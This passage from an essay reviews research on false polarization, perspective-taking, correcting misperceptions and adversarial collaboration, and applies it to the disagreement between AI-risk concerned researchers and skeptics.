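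### Why engaged people often do worse

In American politics, people who follow the dispute closely seem to know less about their opponents than people who don't. More in Common found that the most ideologically committed people on both sides misjudged their opponents' views the most, and that the politically disengaged were three times as accurate. People who read the news "most of the time" made errors nearly three times as large as those of people who read it "only now and then". Moore-Berg and colleagues found that strong liberals and strong conservatives exaggerated the other side's hostility more than moderates did.

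More educated Republicans were no more accurate about Democrats' views than less educated ones. Democrats without a high school diploma were three times as accurate about Republicans' views as Democrats with a postgraduate degree. More in Common thinks this is because highly educated Democrats have fewer Republican friends.

People who already see their opponents as extreme may follow the news and campaign because they are alarmed, so none of this proves that learning about politics makes people less accurate. Lees, Cikara and Druckman (2024, *Why partisans feel hated*) followed the same Americans through the 2020 election and found that differences between people and changes within one person were related to meta-perceptions in different ways. So even if frequent posters are less accurate about their opponents, someone who starts posting more won't necessarily become less accurate.

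Disengaged people may also have been accurate without knowing much, just as language researchers in 2022 could be accurate on evenly split questions by guessing about half. Someone who has read their opponents' most alarming statements may greatly overestimate how many of them hold a view, yet understand the view itself far better.

### Imagining what someone thinks and asking them

A critic answering Hubinger or LeCun needs to know what that person thinks, and the average view of a camp is little help. Research on *empathic accuracy*, the ability to infer another person's thoughts and feelings, usually finds that people do better than chance but are often wrong. Common advice is to imagine oneself in the other person's position.

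Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, ran 25 experiments to test the advice to take another person's perspective. Participants tried to read emotions from faces, tell real smiles from fake ones, spot lies, or predict a stranger's or partner's preferences. Some first had to imagine being the other person, which made them slightly less accurate overall, by 0.23 standard deviations. About two thirds of the people who read a description of one of these tests had expected it to improve accuracy.

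The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking for the partner's opinions. In each of 104 couples, together for ten years on average, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent that time asking for their partner's opinion on half or all of the statements.

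| What the predictor did first | Average error in scale points | Exact predictions out of 20 | Exact predictions they thought they had made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about every statement | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Someone guessing at random would get about 2.9 exactly right. Among partners who had been together for ten years, those who received no special instructions got only two more than that, and those who imagined their partner's day got only one more.

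Predictors were clearly most accurate when they asked their partners, which is unsurprising, since they had just heard the answers. But even predictors who had asked about everything got fewer than half exactly right, because their partners had answered in words and the predictors had to turn those words into numbers. A superforecaster who has heard an AI expert call extinction "a serious possibility" has the same problem when predicting whether the expert will say 3% or 10%.

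Predictors had little idea how well they had done. All five groups were about equally confident, and those who thought they had got more answers right were hardly more likely to have done so. Confidence was as poor a guide to accuracy as in the imitation experiments, even though these people had known each other for years.

Asking made predictions more accurate only for the statements that couples had discussed. Eyal and colleagues had chosen statements on which a person's answers were unrelated, so hearing one answer didn't help predict another. Views about alignment are more closely connected, and a skeptic who learns why Hubinger worries about training on long tasks can probably predict some of his other views. But predicting one view from another can also lead to mistakes, as it would have with Stella and Vincent, the two concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration who drew opposite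 conclusions from rapid economic growth.

These experiments tested only whether an extra effort of imagination helped, because people in the comparison groups were also already trying to work out what the other person thought. They don't show that thinking about opponents is useless. Studying an opponent's essays, for example, is closer to asking them what they think than to spending five minutes imagining their day. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of this research, says that such efforts of imagination are likely to help only in very specific circumstances, and recommends getting the other person's own account instead.

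Looking at what another person is looking at can also help people understand that person. Eyal and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guessed someone's emotional reactions to a series of images. They were far more accurate when they saw the images than when they watched the person's face, but they overestimated how much they could learn from the face. A skeptic might likewise learn more about a concerned researcher's views by studying the experiments that alarmed that researcher than by watching them argue on a podcast.

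Eyal and colleagues also explain how a badly chosen set of questions can make people look perceptive. If researchers ask Democrats and Republicans only about issues on which the parties disagree, anyone who assumes the other side thinks the opposite will score well. The same would happen in a test on alignment that used only disagreements. Someone who assumed that Christiano rejects everything Yudkowsky says would get a perfect score on the 27 disagreements in Christiano's list, despite being wrong about the 19 agreements.

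### Misjudging a camp while imitating its members

American partisans think the other party is about twice as extreme as it is, yet in the experiment by Mastroianni and colleagues they could pass as members of that party. Both findings can be true because a convincing imitation of the other side need not be typical of it, as in Yeomans's study.

A concerned researcher could pass an ideological Turing test and still be badly wrong about skeptics as a group. Suppose she believes that most skeptics think AI will never match human intelligence, when only a fifth do. If she writes an essay in the voice of such a skeptic, skeptical judges may well accept it, because some of their colleagues hold this view. The judges may even share her mistake about how common the view is, as the conservatives at Stanford did about other conservatives. When replying to skeptics in general, she would then spend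 most of her time on an argument that four fifths of them don't make.

### From voters to AI researchers

AI researchers have an advantage over voters because they can easily learn their opponents' views from the opponents themselves. The field is small, many of its members publish their reasons, and a researcher who is unsure what a colleague thinks can ask. Voters mostly hear about the other party from journalists, politicians and friends.

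But researchers who read each other still learn mainly about the people who write the most. Someone who has read everything by Yudkowsky and Soares knows their views well but may misjudge what the average alignment researcher expects. Even the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey overestimated how pessimistic their colleagues were, much as liberals and conservatives overestimated how extreme their own side's views of the Howard Beach incident were.

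Expertise is unlikely to prevent people from overestimating their differences. Westfall and colleagues cite a study of a dispute over which books English departments should teach, in which the two sides also did this. AI researchers have labels for each other, such as "doomer" and "skeptic", and can easily explain disagreement by saying that a skeptic is optimistic because an AI company pays them, or that a concerned researcher's fear comes from science fiction. Someone who accepts such an explanation may expect the opponent to hold all the opinions that go with it.

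The ratio of about two should not carry over to the main dispute, however, because the actual gap there is already large. In the 2023 collaboration, the two groups' median probabilities of existential catastrophe were 0.10% and 25%, a gap of 24.9 percentage points. Someone who thought the skeptics' median was 0.001% would perceive a gap of 25.0 points, so the ratio would be almost exactly 1, although the guess would be wrong by a factor of 100 in odds. To double the gap, they would have to think the concerned group's median was about 50%.

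False polarization is more likely on questions where the two sides nearly agree. The same skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at almost all economically relevant mental work, and the concerned participants gave 88%. A concerned researcher who assumed that skeptics doubt AI's potential might have guessed that they would say 50%. The perceived gap would then be 38 points, 19 times the actual gap of two. A survey that asked each camp to estimate only the other's probability of catastrophe would miss this mistake.

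## What happens when misperceptions are corrected or opponents work together

If people exaggerate how extreme their opponents are, an obvious remedy is to tell them what their opponents really think. Suppose a concerned researcher believes that most skeptics expect AI to stay weak, then learns that the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration expected AI to become about as capable by 2100 as the concerned participants did. She might lower her estimate of the risk, since people who take AI's potential seriously still don't expect a catastrophe soon. She might dislike skeptics less. Or she might keep her estimate and her feelings but stop writing essays about how powerful AI will become and argue about timing instead.

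Correcting misperceptions or having opponents work together may change what people believe, how hostile they are, or the quality of their dispute. Researchers have mostly studied these changes separately, and a method that improves one may do nothing for the others.

### Telling partisans what the other side believes

The largest experiments are on American politics, and the early ones were encouraging. *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy* (Druckman 2022) summarises two of them. Braley and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans about seven anti-democratic acts, such as ignoring controversial rulings by the other party's judges. On average, people thought members of the other party would probably commit more than five of the seven, when the true figure was about 1.35. After learning this, people reduced their own support for such acts by 25%. In a similar experiment,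 Mernyk and colleagues found that people overestimated the other party's support for political violence by 245% to 442%, and that correcting this misperception reduced their own support by 29% to 44%. These are relative changes, so a 25% reduction would take someone from 20 to 15 on a scale of 100.

Other corrections reduced hostility. *Reducing explicit blatant dehumanization by correcting exaggerated meta-perceptions*, by Landry, Schooler and colleagues, reports three preregistered studies in which partisans dehumanized the other party less after being told that it dehumanized them less than they thought. In a study of 202 people described in Puryear's *Overestimation of Opponents’ Immorality Fuels Political Divide*, just learning that an opponent condemned basic moral wrongs had a similar effect. The experiments that found false polarization in 26 countries also found that correcting it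 helped.

*Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* (Dias, Aarslew and colleagues, 2024) tested these claims in three ways. The first was a repeated survey of 9,810 American partisans between autumn 2022 and autumn 2023. The same person's estimate of the other party's support for violence or undemocratic practices often moved by 16 to 23 percentage points from one survey to another, according to the journal's summary, *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024). Hostility stayed fairly stable. Dias and colleagues concluded that people hold these perceptions too weakly for them to be a major cause of hostility, and that ordinary fluctuations would outweigh most corrections within a month.

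The surveys alone don't establish this. Someone with a settled but vague belief that the other party is dangerous might say 40% one month and 60% the next because they aren't sure which number to use. Random movements in both directions cancel out across thousands of people, so they wouldn't hide a lasting change in the average.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,846 people provide better evidence. Dias and colleagues changed what Americans believed about the other party's demographics, policy views and support for undemocratic practices. This had no consistent effect on animosity or on support for violence or undemocratic practices. Some participants saw and believed false statistics that made the other party look worse than they had thought, but they became no more hostile. If misperceptions were an important cause of hostility, making them worse should have increased it.

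Dias and colleagues also pooled 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and found only weak evidence that corrections work. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* reports that Ahler and Sood reduced hostility by correcting people's beliefs about who belongs to each party, such as how many Republicans are rich. In their own study, Dias and colleagues also corrected beliefs about demographics but found no consistent effect, which conflicts directly with the earlier result.

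Part of the explanation may be that in most experiments nobody contradicts the correction. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, built on the experiments of Braley and Mernyk with a study of 1,384 partisans. He found that corrections had no effect when people also received competing information, either a warning that polls are unreliable or a less flattering account of the other party. AI researchers are in much the same position, since someone who reads a survey showing that most alignment researchers are moderately hopeful will probably see several posts that week from researchers who are not.

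### What a correction could change about alignment

Correcting a mistaken belief is most likely to change attitudes that depend on it. In Druckman's account of democratic norms, citizens punish their own leaders for breaking the rules as long as they expect the other party's supporters to punish theirs. A Democrat who thinks Republicans would let a Republican president ignore the courts has less reason to restrain a Democratic one. If she learns that most Republicans would object, she has more reason to restrain a president from her own party.

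Estimates of alignment difficulty don't depend on opponents in this way. Whether developers can give a powerful system the goals they intend depends on the system and their methods, not on whether LeCun's critics describe him fairly. Learning what LeCun thinks should change a concerned researcher's estimate only if it gives her an argument or evidence she hadn't considered, or if she trusts his judgment enough to move towards his view.

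Correcting a misperception can help more with practical questions. Suppose a skeptic refuses to support outside testing of AI models because he thinks concerned researchers want it as a first step towards banning all AI research. If he learns that most of them don't want such a ban, he may support the testing without becoming any more worried about alignment.

People may also need correcting about their own side. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes research by You and Lee, who found that partisans think their own party expects more hostility towards opponents than most members personally want. Correcting this belief reduced dislike of the other party and support for violence. Alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey overestimated their colleagues' pessimism, and researchers who make this mistake might likewise feel freer to express hope after seeing the results.

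### Arguing the other side's case

Working out how to argue for opponents takes much more effort than reading a statistic about them. Gamba and colleagues had 203 people, mostly students, argue about divisive policies such as abortion law, randomly assigning each to defend their own side or the opposite one. In the debate sessions, participants prepared for 25 minutes and then argued in pairs by anonymous text chat. In the writing sessions, they prepared a persuasive statement but had no opponent. To win, a participant had to convince judges that they had the better argument and that they were sincere.

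Before the session, straight after it, and two to six weeks later, the researchers measured each person's position on the policy and how warmly they felt towards someone who disagreed with them about it. The table gives the changes, measured in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more warmth towards opponents or, for position, movement towards the opposing view or the middle. An asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

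| Outcome | Change after writing for the opposite side | Difference from writing for one's own side | Change after debating for the opposite side | Difference from debating for one's own side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, straight after | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.11* |
| Warmth, weeks later | −0.15* | −0.15* | 0.37 | 0.21* |
| Position, straight after | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Position, weeks later | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.22* |

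Gamba and colleagues conclude that writing increases empathy briefly, while debate reduces animosity for longer. They measured warmth, which is related to empathy but doesn't show whether anyone understood an opponent's feelings. People who debated for the opposite side were still warmer towards opponents weeks later, but not detectably more so than people who had debated for their own side. Talking to an opponent at all may therefore have helped as much as arguing the opponent's case.

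The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to writing or debate, which makes the two harder to compare. They first ran 13 debate sessions with 151 people in total, then six writing sessions with only 52.

The effect on people's positions is clearer, at least for writing. Participants moved towards whichever view they had been told to defend, whether or not it was the better one. If concerned researchers and skeptics argued each other's side, their estimates might move closer together without either group learning anything new about AI, so the convergence would be poor evidence about how hard alignment is.

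Convincing the judges also made no clear difference. Participants whom the judges thought sincere changed no more than the others, and those who won on both counts moved slightly less on the policy straight after the session. So a skeptic might pass as a concerned researcher without becoming more concerned, or might fail to pass and still change his mind while trying.

### Restating an opponent before replying

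Dennett's advice to restate an opponent's view fairly before criticising it is partly about persuasion, since an opponent who feels understood may be more willing to listen. In *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, Younis (2026) ran three experiments with 200 people each to test how such restatements affect an audience. Participants read six exchanges in which two speakers disagreed about which of two charities deserved a donation. The first speaker gave two arguments. The second restated them accurately, misrepresented them or didn't mention them, and then always gave the same argument for the other charity.

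| Readers' rating of the second speaker, from 1 to 7 | No restatement | Accurate restatement | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 4.72 | 4.76 | 4.37 |
| Reasonableness | 4.75 | 4.82 | 4.08 |

People trusted the second speaker less and found the reply less reasonable when it misrepresented the first speaker. Restating the arguments accurately had no detectable advantage over ignoring them. In the third experiment, Younis found no significant differences in how persuasive people considered the second speaker or in which charity they would choose.

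These results give critics some reason to avoid distorting a view, but little reason to expect that describing it well will persuade anyone. But the test was limited. The second speaker never attempted the last step in Dennett's method, which is to refute the arguments he had restated. The participants were also onlookers, whereas Dennett was mainly concerned with the effect on the person described. Nobody seems to have tested whether Yudkowsky, for example, would take a criticism more seriously if it began with a summary he accepted.

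Readers in the experiments could also compare each restatement with the original directly above it. Someone reading a skeptic's essay about "doomers" usually can't make that comparison and may never notice a distortion. Younis cites an earlier experiment by Bizer and colleagues in which using a straw man made a political candidate more appealing to people with little personal stake in the election. Misrepresenting an opponent may therefore backfire only when readers know or care enough to check.

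### Opponents who design a test together

Opponents in an adversarial collaboration have to summarize each other's views fairly and also agree on what observation would count against each of them. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that did bring the two sides closer. When people look at a display of faces, they tend to overestimate the percentage that belong to a minority. Two camps of researchers disagreed about whether people overestimate more when the minority group in the display is also a minority where the viewer lives.

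The researchers used large language models to extract and arrange the competing claims, identify the central disagreements and suggest experiments to test the claims. People then refined these designs into two preregistered experiments that varied both which ethnic group was the minority in the display and which was the minority in the participants' communities.

Varying both the displays and the participants' surroundings lets the experiment separate the two explanations. Suppose group A is a minority in one town and group B is a minority in another, and people in both towns see some displays with few A faces and others with few B faces. If only the numbers on the screen matter, people in the two towns should overestimate by about the same amount. If their surroundings matter too, people in each town should overestimate their local minority more. A general tendency to notice one group's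 faces couldn't produce that reversal between towns.

People generally overestimated the percentage of minority faces, and overestimated it more when the group was also a minority in their community. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses became more similar. Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the AI systems may have contributed little to this change. They think AI can make the process easier to start and make it seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. AI may have more difficulty doing that in a dispute about alignment, where some participants wouldn't regard an AI company's model as impartial.

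Such clear results are unusual. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested whether conservatives, people at both extremes, or neither group are especially slow to change their beliefs when they see evidence. Two studies with 6,181 Americans linked general and social conservatism to rigidity, but only weakly. A researcher who had expected no difference could reasonably think one this small hardly mattered.

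For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark asked 29 scholars from 13 collaborations about their experience. About 34% said the work had changed their own or their opponents' beliefs, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of these scholars said they had learned when each side's theory holds. One of the 29 said people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider".

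The scholars were more positive about the quality of the work. Most thought their joint study was better than their other research, and nobody thought it was worse. Conflict was rare and mostly minor, perhaps because neutral arbiters prevented some of it. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which condition was which, and some kept the two sides in separate email threads during negotiations. Of the 29 scholars, 27 would take part in another collaboration, though nine of them would do so only in particular circumstances.

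The survey probably makes the method look better than it is. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, including some from a collaboration that had failed, but only scholars who had finished or nearly finished a project replied. Tetlock and Clark also promote the method. The survey relied on memory instead of measuring beliefs before and after. No scholar said the results favoured the opponent's theory over their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough. Perhaps the losers didn't reply, or both sides of the same experiment thought they had won.

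### Who changed their minds at a talk on AI risk

Outside these collaborations, people usually hear about AI risk from someone arguing for one side. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at one such event. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human goals better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

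Of about 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
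|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew less changed their estimates more. Estimates before the event didn't differ much with familiarity, so this wasn't because the better informed were already more worried. The simplest explanation is that people who had heard the arguments before had already taken them into account. The result for experts is very uncertain, because the 20% who lowered their estimates were two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been more receptive to the counterarguments.

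Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, which had no comparison group. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have given higher numbers because they felt that was expected of them. Attendees also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, so someone Soares had just surprised might have decided they had known only a little.

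The survey measured changes in belief but did not test whether respondents could explain Soares's argument or a skeptic's reply to it. Confidence also rose most among those who had known a little beforehand, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. A newcomer might have moved from 30% to 70% because the argument was sound, because Soares was a good speaker, or because an hour of discussion made extinction easier to imagine.

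### Whether lasting disagreement is a sign of misunderstanding

Concerned researchers and skeptics often take the other side's failure to change its mind as proof that it hasn't understood. Whether this is a reasonable inference depends on how often people who do understand each other continue to disagree:

odds of misunderstanding after seeing the disagreement last = odds before × (chance it lasts if they misunderstand ÷ chance it lasts if they understand)

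Suppose an observer thinks two researchers are equally likely to understand or misunderstand each other, and expects a disagreement based on misunderstanding to last 95% of the time. If researchers who understood each other kept disagreeing only 20% of the time, a lasting disagreement would raise the probability of misunderstanding from 50% to 83%. If they kept disagreeing 80% of the time, the probability would rise only to 54%.

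For disputes like the one about alignment, the truth is probably much nearer to 80%. Scientists who designed an experiment with their opponents had to learn what those opponents predicted, yet they seldom gave up their own theories. Some may still have misunderstood each other, but disagreement can last for other good reasons. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, a lecture on research into short-term memory, warns that one or two joint experiments won't settle a debate that has gone on for a decade. In consciousness research, according to *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, opponents looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction may settle for one that hardly matters to any of the theories, so a theorist can accept the result without giving up the theory.

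Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* points out that adversarial collaboration is also less likely to work when people disagree about what counts as valid evidence. That disagreement is a large part of the dispute about AI risk. Many skeptics give little weight to theoretical arguments about systems that don't exist yet, while concerned researchers think those arguments are the best evidence anyone will have before it is too late. Two people could state each other's positions perfectly and still disagree about how much weight such arguments deserve, so it is no surprise that the forecasts in the 2023 collaboration hardly converged.

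To show that LeCun misunderstands Yudkowsky, or the reverse, one therefore has to find a mistake in his understanding of the other's view. Flint's belief that the concerned side's argument requires "super-sentience" is evidence of such a mistake, and it would have been just as strong if Flint had ended the project agreeing with that side.
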